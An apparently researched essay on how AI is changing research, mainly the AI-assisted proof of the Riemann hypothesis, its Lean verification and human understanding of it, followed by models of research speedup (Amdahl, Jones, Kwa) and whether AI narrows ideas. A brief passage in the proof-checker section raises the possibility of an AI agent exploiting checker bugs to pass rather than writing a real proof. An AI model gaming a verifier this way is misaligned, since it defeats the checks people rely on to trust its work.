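A result is a qualitative gain from thinking together only if people could not reach it without AI and the AI could not reach it without people. If the AI could have done the work alone, the gain comes from automation, even if a person took part. Fewer results will pass this test as models improve. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge guided Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but he reports that Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

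The dilemma is about who finds a result, but people may still think differently after learning from a result they didn't find. Go professionals did after studying with programs that needed no human partner. There are also several reasons to think people will continue to take part in making discoveries.

People still choose many of the questions. This matters little when a list already exists, as with the Millennium Prize problems, but it matters more in macrostrategy, where researchers have to find questions whose answers would change a decision. People also apply results to other problems, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did. But models can do both of these things too, and there is no obvious reason people should stay better at either.

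The argument from values would apply even if models were good at every task. A model might predict the wishes of a town's residents better than their council can, but this would not give it the right to decide for them. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, argue that people should keep authority over the goals, what counts as valid and how to interpret the results. In their example of a social survey, an AI interviewer can rephrase questions and ask follow-ups, while researchers decide what the survey is for and what the answers mean. Wu and colleagues warn that people can lose the ability to make such decisions well, because the tasks easiest to hand over are often the ones from which junior staff learn good judgement.

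However, people can supply values without doing much thinking. A customer who orders fish in a restaurant decides what the kitchen will make, but doesn't help cook it. People have to think more when they can't say what they want until they have seen what is possible. Suppose a town council asks a model for a faster bus network. The fastest network skips the stop outside the hospital, and the councillors realise that some journeys matter more to them than others. They change the goal, and the next plan reveals another conflict, between the needs of commuters and schoolchildren.

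After several rounds, the council has a plan and priorities that nobody had at the start. The model could have drawn the same routes on the first day, but it could not have identified them as the right ones without predicting how the councillors would change their minds. Even then, the councillors might well have rejected the plan, because it would have been based on priorities they had not yet formed.

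## Checking and understanding as limits

Suppose a model gives a city's water engineers a new pumping schedule that should cut their electricity use by a fifth. They can check whether it does by running it for a month, but that won't help them understand why it works. If the city then builds another reservoir, they may not know how to adapt the schedule without asking the model again.

In mathematics, someone who found a proof normally understood it, had checked most of it along the way, and could see where else the method might work. AI can now produce a proof before anyone understands it, so checking, understanding and building on a result can each limit progress separately.

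### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1/1<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, or points in a plane. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only at points whose first coordinate is ½. These zeros determine how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*.

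On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

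The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about an easier analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that a set has few points, Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero many times at each of them, as (*x* − 1)<sup>3</sup> is zero three times at *x* = 1. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at every point in the set, the set has at most ten points.

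Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude instead proposed a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift does roughly the job of one repeat. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested about √*X* lifts, or a million lifts when *X* is a trillion. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians.

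The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters in July expected a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected one around 2035. The proof therefore passes the feasibility test about as well as any result could. But when Alpöge released it, he had not mastered much of the mathematics it uses. He published 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because he did not think he could write anything readable. He first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but the real figure was about 60,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted the first figure was a joke and that most of the length was probably unnecessary.

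### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof. This check requires no understanding of what the argument is about, even from the person running it.

People can still be wrong about what a formal proof proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers without code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Of the 290 theorems that do have Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to the same post as quoted by TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon.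 One of those papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

Alpöge's proof passed a much stricter examination within a day. Mathematicians usually need months to assess an important proof, as Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked this one. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, some written independently in different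 programming languages, accepted the proof. People only had to be sure of the short statement at the end, because computers checked the 17 million lines before it.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. He has not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. He still built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes that set theory is sound, which very few mathematicians doubt. With con-leche and several other checkers accepting the Riemann proof, an error in it is far less likely than in an ordinary published paper.

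*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes trust in mathematics as moving from referees to Lean. Few other subjects can make the same move, because Lean can't confirm that a claim about cancer or interest rates is true of the world. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports Tao's view that people can now generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem and that the bottleneck is now verifying and evaluating them.

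Extra theories can slow a researcher down. Suppose a biologist thinks of ten explanations for a strange result, one of them right, and can test one a week. On average, she finds the right one in five or six weeks. If a model gives her a thousand explanations, again with one right, finding it by testing them in random order would take nearly ten years on average. The model helps her only if it can also pick out the promising ones, or if the right explanation was not among her own ten.

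### What mathematicians understand so far

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check. At a minute a line, a person would need about 140 working years to read the original and about eight months to read this version. But Sernau also posted an edition meant to be readable, which has 300,000 lines. Shortening a proof and making it easier to understand are different tasks, and here they conflicted.

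Other mathematicians have begun to map the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and summarises it in three steps, roughly as follows:

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a bound close to √*x* throughout some very long stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches as far out as anyone likes.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the ½ line, the sum would have to break that bound somewhere in those stretches. So there is no such zero.
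3. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

Experts know the methods behind the second and third steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which the written explanations leave incomplete. Rubinstein drafted a guide for human readers with three AI systems, and it had reached 265 pages two days after the release. It reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis, but Holtz notes in the abstract that the key arithmetic bound is "*not* derived here". Two weeks after the release, a number theorist could learn from these accounts how the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not why the bound is true.

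Two weeks is little time, and interest is intense. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak about the proof.

A formal proof can also help people understand an argument. In 2019 Peter Scholze proved a theorem, but the proof was so hard to keep in his head that he still had small doubts about it. A team led by Johan Commelin checked the proof in Lean and simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze said Lean had helped them work through it. Someone studying a formal proof can remove an assumption and see which later steps fail, which is hard to do reliably with a printed paper. The map of the Riemann proof uses a similar technique. Its makers checked the second and third steps separately, with the bound as an explicit assumption, and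 confirmed that nothing else was missing from those steps.

### Using a result without understanding it

People can build on a theorem in at least two ways, one of which requires no understanding of the proof. Number theorists had proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those theorems now hold without that condition, and nobody had to learn about theta lifts to remove it.

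For example, a method that Gary Miller devised in the 1970s tests whether a number *n* is prime by trying a series of small numbers, any of which may show that *n* is not prime. Alpöge also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis, which guarantees that if *n* is not prime, some number up to 2(ln *n*)<sup>2</sup> will show it. For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 trials, which a computer can do easily. This changes little in practice, because there were already other ways to be certain, but it shows how a programmer can rely on a proof that no one can explain.

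However, someone who wants to use the method on another problem needs to know which parts of the argument are essential and which are accidents of how Claude and Alpöge found it. Theorists could apply Claude's 3SUM algorithm elsewhere partly because two of them had figured out how it worked and simplified it.

Lean code can make this kind of borrowing easier or harder. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that a well-coordinated effort to formalize mathematics could greatly expand mathematical discovery, but that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. One risk is that two groups define the same object differently. Neither can use the other's theorems until someone proves that the definitions agree. A library with thousands of such mismatches could be correct throughout and still almost useless.

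### What people learn from slow proofs

Three months before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026) argued in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians want more than a solution to a problem. They need to know the proof is correct, since every mathematician with a public email address receives false proofs of famous conjectures, and they need to be able to follow it. Tao describes five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work, and it finally enters the textbooks in its best form. He expects AI to speed up the early stages much more than the late ones, so that finished proofs accumulate faster than people can digest them.

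Tao considers the textbook stage the slowest and most valuable. He points out that AI depends on it, because models learn mathematics from what people have already digested. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, adds that training on published papers and online forums reportedly worked less well than AI companies had hoped, and that the companies had to pay mathematicians to write new material.

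Tao thinks writing can be too clear. Human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. An AI can polish a proof until the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, Tao came to understand Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through papers of his that frustrated him. This shows that difficulty can teach, but Tao is one of the best mathematicians alive, and plenty of other readers must have given up on the same papers.

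He also worries more generally about what people miss when a machine goes straight from the question to the answer. According to The Decoder, he thinks people who work slowly on a proof also become experts, find new questions and record instructive dead ends. He compares mathematics to a town built for walking. Cars get people across it faster but clog the streets, and he would rather build separate roads for them than redesign the town. For AI, such a road might be a library of rough machine-made proofs for people to improve.

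Collas goes further and calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue. People can copy a theorem, but each reader has to rebuild the understanding. He quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. Collas argues that checking that a proof is correct is now the easier half of the work, while reading, repairing and teaching it takes years and hardly anyone pays for it.

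Collas defines "understanding" as human understanding, so by definition a machine can't supply it. His claim is therefore partly about what mathematics is for, and an engineer who only needs the answer could reasonably disagree. But whether AI makes new kinds of human thinking possible is a question about human understanding, which Collas considers the product of mathematics, and counting proofs can't answer it.

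Tao suggests that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk about a result should not publish it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a similar rule for 2027. Its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. An author could still read out a script that a model wrote, so live questions would be a better test. Under Tao's rule, Alpöge would have had to wait, and everyone else would have gone without a correct proof in the meantime. Alpöge's plan to publish the code at once and the paper later seems better, as long as someone does write the paper.

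### Keeping the ability to judge

All this assumes that there will still be people who can judge an explanation. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, review research on the effects of long-term reliance on AI. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made the specialists more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. They also warn that people who use AI to get around a gap in their skills can feel competent without having learned much. People need expertise to notice the AI's mistakes, so someone who is losing it may be slow to notice the loss.

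The evidence is mixed. Denton and colleagues also report that computer tutors improved learning even before chatbots existed, and that generative AI can help learners develop when its designers plan the support carefully. Professional Go players study with programs but compete without them, so they keep practising unaided and soon discover what they haven't learned. A doctor who has AI help with every patient gets no such practice. A hospital could restore some of it by having specialists judge a few cases a week before they see the AI's opinion, which would also show whether their skill was slipping.

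### Whether a proof nobody understands extends human thought

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can understand and share. We trust a colleague's measurement because we trust the colleague, but in principle anyone can work through a proof and see that it is right. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because a proof passed Lean's check is trusting the checkers.

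The objection is stronger because most mathematicians were already confident that the hypothesis was true. Computers had checked trillions of zeros and found every one on the line. Mathematicians hoped that a proof would show them why, but so far it has mainly made them certain of something they already expected.

Whether or not we call the Lean code a proof, people can now use the hypothesis without worrying that it might be false. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that accepting a fact on trust doesn't give anyone a new way to think.

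One reply is that science has always relied on results taken on trust. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians borrow tools from fields they don't know. In 1976 a computer also checked nearly two thousand cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map. But people had designed that argument and knew why checking those cases was sufficient. When Alpöge released his proof, perhaps nobody understood why its central bound holds. The history of results taken on trust shows that people can use such a theorem well, but not that it has changed how they think.

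AI may also be able to teach people what it has found. Eight days after the release, Casey Dunn of Yale published *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive lesson that Claude Fable 5.2 made at his request. It starts with a sum that a schoolchild could do by hand, lets the reader move sliders to see how the zeta function behaves, and includes a chapter on the new proof. Much of the lesson covers ideas that teachers have been refining since the eighteenth century, so it is a weak test of whether AI can explain new results. Tao finds that AI often dwells on trivial points and hurries through the new ones. Explaining Claude's bound would require the opposite, though he expects models to improve.

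The best reply is that understanding often comes later. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow, and the first large reduction in length took only five days. Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37, and Go professionals also needed time to learn from such programs. If number theorists learn to use chains of theta lifts on their own problems, the Riemann proof will have had an effect similar to that of the Go programs.

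Some proofs may be impossible to simplify like this. Logicians have shown that, in any reasonable formal system, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. If AI proves one of those, people will be able to check it and use it, but they won't be able to rewrite the proof into an argument as short as Stepanov's.

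## How slow steps limit the gain in research

Mathematicians take much longer to digest a proof than an AI system takes to write one. Other fields have even slower steps. Cells take days to grow, and patients take years to get better or worse. A step that doesn't speed up is a bottleneck, because it limits the speed of the whole process.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The same limit applies to research. Suppose a biologist's project takes 50 weeks, of which she spends 40 on desk work (reading, planning, analysing and writing) and 10 waiting for cells to grow. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, the project takes 14 weeks, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI makes the desk work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.4 weeks. Even if the desk work took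 no time, she would still wait 10 weeks for the cells, so the project can never go more than five times as fast.

Let *p* be the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and let *k* be how many times faster that part becomes. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*, so the speedup is 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*). As *k* grows, *p*/*k* shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). If *p* = 0.8, this limit is five. Licklider's estimate for his own thinking, between six and seven times as fast, is the same limit with *p* = 0.85.

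Once AI has made the biologist's desk work ten times as fast, speeding it up tenfold again would save 3.6 weeks, while halving the wait for the cells would save 5 weeks.

The limit of five applies to a single project. If the biologist has the laboratory space, she can start other projects while her cells grow. With 4 weeks of desk work per project instead of 40, she could finish ten times as many projects in a year. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last one, she has to wait every time, and the limit still applies.

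### Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law assumes that the share of work AI can speed up is fixed, but the model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) lets that share grow. In this model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

The model treats progress as an average of what a team gets done on each task, and a number called θ (theta) determines which kind of average. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises one task's output to a million. The ordinary average (θ = 1) rises to about 500,000. The harmonic mean (θ = −1), which depends mostly on the smaller number, rises only to just under 2. Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1.

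Jones then asks what happens if machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, and the team divides the same budget among its tasks in the best way. If a share *s* of the budget used to go on machines, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

(1 − (1 − λ<sup>−*b*</sup>)*s*)<sup>−1/*b*</sup>, where *b* = θ/(θ − 1).

With θ = −1, *b* is ½. About a third of research spending goes on things other than staff, so Jones sets *s* at ⅓. Machines a hundred times as productive then roughly double the rate of progress. Infinitely productive machines multiply it by (⅔)<sup>−2</sup>, or 2.25.

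Amdahl's law alone would give a gain of 1.5. The gain rises to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5) because the team no longer has to pay for the machines' tasks, so it can spend 1.5 times as much on staff, who then get through their work 1.5 times as fast. This assumes that money can speed up the slow tasks. If the slow task is following patients for five years, hiring more doctors won't help, and the gain stays near 1.5.

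The one-third share of spending that Jones uses also covers buildings, electricity, telescopes and centrifuges. If AI performs only half of the tasks that machines do now, infinitely good AI speeds up progress by 44 per cent.

AI can do much more by taking over tasks from people. If people keep a share ρ of the tasks they do now and machines are infinitely good at everything else, the limit is (⅔ρ)<sup>−2</sup>:

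| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In this model, applying extreme intelligence to only a few tasks speeds up progress surprisingly little. The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, could not speed up progress tenfold if more than about half of the tasks that researchers do now can't be done on a computer, however clever or numerous the geniuses. If AI took over 80 per cent of people's tasks, a tenfold improvement in the machines' productivity would be roughly enough to reach that speed-up.

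These numbers depend heavily on θ. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found that it was about −1 in the typical field. But they estimated it by comparing the people on research teams, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also offers a simpler argument. His computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate.

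That is good evidence that great speed at one task isn't enough, but we can infer less from it about fields where nearly every task is thinking. Jones expects a superintelligent AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics, and perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit the prediction for mathematics.

### What eight times as much code is worth

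AI companies are a useful test because their researchers adopted AI early and a large part of their work is writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

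In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated the "researcher uplift" from the extra code, meaning how many times faster all researchers would have to work, at everything they do, to get the same benefit without AI. The estimate is his own, and others at METR disagree with it.

In Kwa's simplest model, research output is *C*<sup>β</sup> × *O*<sup>1−β</sup>, where *C* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of everything else a researcher produces, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He sets β at one half, so quadrupling code alone raises output as much as doubling both code and other work. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

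The result depends a good deal on the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If they spent 30 per cent, the same formula gives 1.9, and if they spent 70 per cent, it gives 4.3. Kwa says one half is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

Multiplying the two quantities, as Kwa does, also amounts to assuming that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ (sigma), is 1. This elasticity measures how well more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because a spare left shoe is useless, and high for butter and margarine, because a cook can use either. If code becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to other work, researchers will use about σ per cent more of it relative to other work.

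Nobody knows the right value for AI research, but Kwa found that it hardly affects his answer:

| Elasticity (σ) | How much faster coding must be, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers respond to faster coding by coding less and spending the time on whatever work now limits their progress. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the same eightfold increase. The assumption about bottlenecks in the top row is the same as Jones's θ = −1.

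The close agreement is partly luck, because Kwa shows that the estimated uplift depends least on σ when output has risen about 7.4 times (*e*<sup>2</sup>), and 8 is near that. If Anthropic's engineers had written a hundred times as much code, the same formulas would give an uplift of 10 with σ = 1 but less than 4 with σ = 0.5.

The larger doubts are about the code itself. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, and allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial by METR, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the eightfold increase falls to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

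Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, perhaps partly because coding with AI is fun. But the estimate also assumes that AI helps only with code. If it made other work even 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.8 would become 3.2. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

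Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single measure. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, engineers are writing only about 2.5 times as much useful code, which would make the uplift about 1.6. Both think an uplift of 2 is plausible, so they disagree mostly about how strongly the code figure supports it.

### Computing power, data, experiments and institutions

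Researchers who work 2.8 times as fast don't necessarily make discoveries 2.8 times as fast. A reader of Kwa's note said their team can now test more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. AI researchers also need computers to run experiments. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. By that rule, if researchers worked 2.8 times as fast with the same computers, AI research would move only about 1.8 times as fast.

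It is hard to tell how much of a company's progress comes from AI and how much from additional computing power. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, writes that, according to METR, the pace of Anthropic's progress in AI capabilities doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. METR credited AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers work faster has reason to buy them more computing power. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

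Better thinking might partly replace computing power if researchers design cleverer experiments and run fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time, so they could see how far the companies shifted towards it. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make thinking and computing good substitutes.

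But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, and those models keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments of that size a company could run, they estimated an elasticity of about zero, which means extra thinking would be useless without extra experiments. Both results come from the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

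Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider the question still open in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They say a shortage of good data could also hold back AI research, though other economists argue that better algorithms mostly get more out of existing data. They expect progress to come in spurts. If AI helps with one part of building a model but not another, progress is fast until the other part accounts for most of the cost, and then it stalls.

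In laboratory sciences, the slow steps are physical. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the lab. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examines 207,000 research sessions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the study estimates that AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16, but that today's technology gives about a twofold gain in computational fields and that laboratory work limits the gain in biology and chemistry. By Amdahl's law, a sixteenfold gain on one project requires that no more than a sixteenth of the work still goes at the old speed. If a biologist spends a fifth of her time waiting for cells, she can gain at most fivefold.

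Some institutional processes take a fixed amount of time. As Anthropic points out, however intelligent people or AI systems are, they must wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and they can't hold an election sooner than the constitution allows. Offices can change their procedures more easily, but they first have to notice which ones are slowing them down. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once engineers were producing much more code.

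### What a fixed list of tasks leaves out

All these calculations start with a list of tasks and estimate how quickly a team can finish it. Jones states explicitly that "humans can do all these tasks". His model can describe machines that do some of them millions of times better, but it assumes there are no tasks that only a machine, or only a person working with one, can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also adds no new tasks to the list; the share that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. Such models can estimate how much faster research might go, but they can't show whether researchers have begun to do something new, because they leave that possibility out.

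In a related argument about Amdahl's law in computer science, John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Suppose the biologist keeps her 50-week schedule and AI makes her desk work a hundred times as fast. In 40 weeks she can do analysis that would once have taken 4,000. Including the wait for the cells, that is about 80 times as much work as before, although AI could never have made the original project more than five times as fast. Neither number shows whether the extra analysis was worth doing or was a new kind of work.

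In April 2026, Claude did extra work of this sort at Anthropic, making more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. A company of that size could have paid someone to do it, so this was a quantitative gain. But it would be misleading to say that AI saved the company four years of work, because nobody was going to do that work otherwise.

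Kwa is cautious in his estimate about code that engineers would never have written by hand, because he takes this as a sign that it isn't worth much. That is usually sensible, since code they could have written but didn't bother to write probably wasn't very useful. The reasoning fails for code they couldn't have written at all. A program that made a new kind of experiment possible might be worth more than everything else they wrote that year, and counting lines of code would not show this.

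Jones could answer that his tasks can be as broad as anyone likes. If the task is "find the shape of this protein", a new method makes machines more productive at it. That is a fair reply for predicting how fast a field will move, but it doesn't distinguish doing the old steps faster from no longer needing them. New tools can also add slow steps. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who notes that computers transformed important parts of particle physics while people still did a large share of the research. New instruments may have created new work for them.

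### When a prediction replaces an experiment

The limit in Amdahl's law depends on which steps are necessary. Suppose a model can predict how the biologist's cells will respond, so that she needs only two weeks in the laboratory to confirm the result. AI could then make her 50-week project up to 25 times as fast, compared with at most 5 times if it only sped up the desk work.

The shapes of proteins are a similar case. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years, and biologists had collected roughly 200,000 in half a century. In 2022 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins. For many purposes, biologists can now look up a predicted shape instead of measuring it. They still run experiments because the predictions are less reliable for some proteins, especially those with loose, flexible parts.

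Jones uses AlphaFold to illustrate how little a huge improvement at one task can do for a larger goal. If finding a protein's shape takes one year of a twelve-year drug project, removing that year makes the project only 9 per cent faster. But AlphaFold also lets biologists compare the shapes of nearly all known proteins, which they could not have done before because measuring 200 million shapes would cost two trillion dollars, even at $10,000 each. This new ability is a qualitative gain by the feasibility test, but someone who measured only the speed of drug development would barely notice it.

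In the same way, KataGo's estimates save Go professionals from testing unusual moves in tournaments. Scientists also replaced experiments with predictions before modern AI. When the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, its laboratories began to rely on computer simulations and smaller experiments to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. They could compare the simulations with records from more than a thousand earlier tests. AlphaFold likewise learned from protein shapes that biologists had already measured, and KataGo could play millions of games against itself.

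Researchers therefore have the best chance of replacing an experiment when they have many past results to learn from or can produce new ones cheaply. Nobody has a record of what a new kind of drug does after thirty years. A model might make a reasonable guess from similar drugs, but a regulator would have to wait to find out whether the guess was right.

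## Whether AI help narrows the range of ideas

AI predictions can replace experiments most easily in fields that already have plenty of data. If that draws researchers towards those fields, science could speed up while studying a narrower range of topics.

People who fear that AI will narrow the range of ideas may think that language models only recombine what people already know, so working with one will never lead anyone to a truly new idea. Or they may think that people who use the same models will converge on the same ideas. Either worry could be right without the other, since a model that only recombined old ideas could still combine them differently for each user, and a very original model could still give everyone the same advice.

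### The argument that models only recombine

*Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in Strategy Science, argues that language models of the current design "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs". A model learns to predict the next word of a text, giving most weight to the patterns that appear most often in its training data. It then writes by choosing among the most likely next words. It is therefore unlikely to produce an idea that hardly anyone has written down, and even less likely to produce one that contradicts what everyone has written. The argument applies to breakthroughs because they contradict several accepted beliefs at once.

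Its main example is the iPhone. In 2006 phone makers believed that a good smartphone needed a keyboard or stylus, a removable battery, a stripped-down operating system, a plastic screen and a fast 3G connection. Apple rejected all five. According to the paper, a model trained on the text of 2006 would have suggested a slightly better BlackBerry. A user could have told the model to reject an accepted belief, but would not have known which one.

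However, five yes-or-no choices allow only 32 phones, and anyone could list them in ten minutes. Knowing that this one would sell was much harder. In mathematics, researchers can use a proof checker to separate good ideas from bad ones, so they can safely doubt almost anything. On the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove a statement and others to disprove it.

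The inference from rare words to rare ideas is also weak. The paper's other example is Einstein's theory of relativity, but one of that theory's predictions, "a moving clock runs slow", contains no unusual words. AI companies also train models by rewarding them for solving problems, which can teach them methods that rarely appear in text.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author are more cautious in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026). They sorted AI's mathematical results into two groups, counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and applications of known techniques to problems where nobody had thought of using them. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old guess about points in a plane, it used ideas from algebraic number theory. Schneier and his co-author think an expert in that field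 would probably have found a counterexample by looking for one, but had no reason to look because most mathematicians believed the conjecture. The two writers had not yet seen an AI develop a substantial new theory to solve a problem, but they expected to, probably "sooner rather than later".

The unit distance result already counts against *Mean Articulation Machines*, because the model contradicted what most experts believed. So does Claude's 3SUM algorithm.

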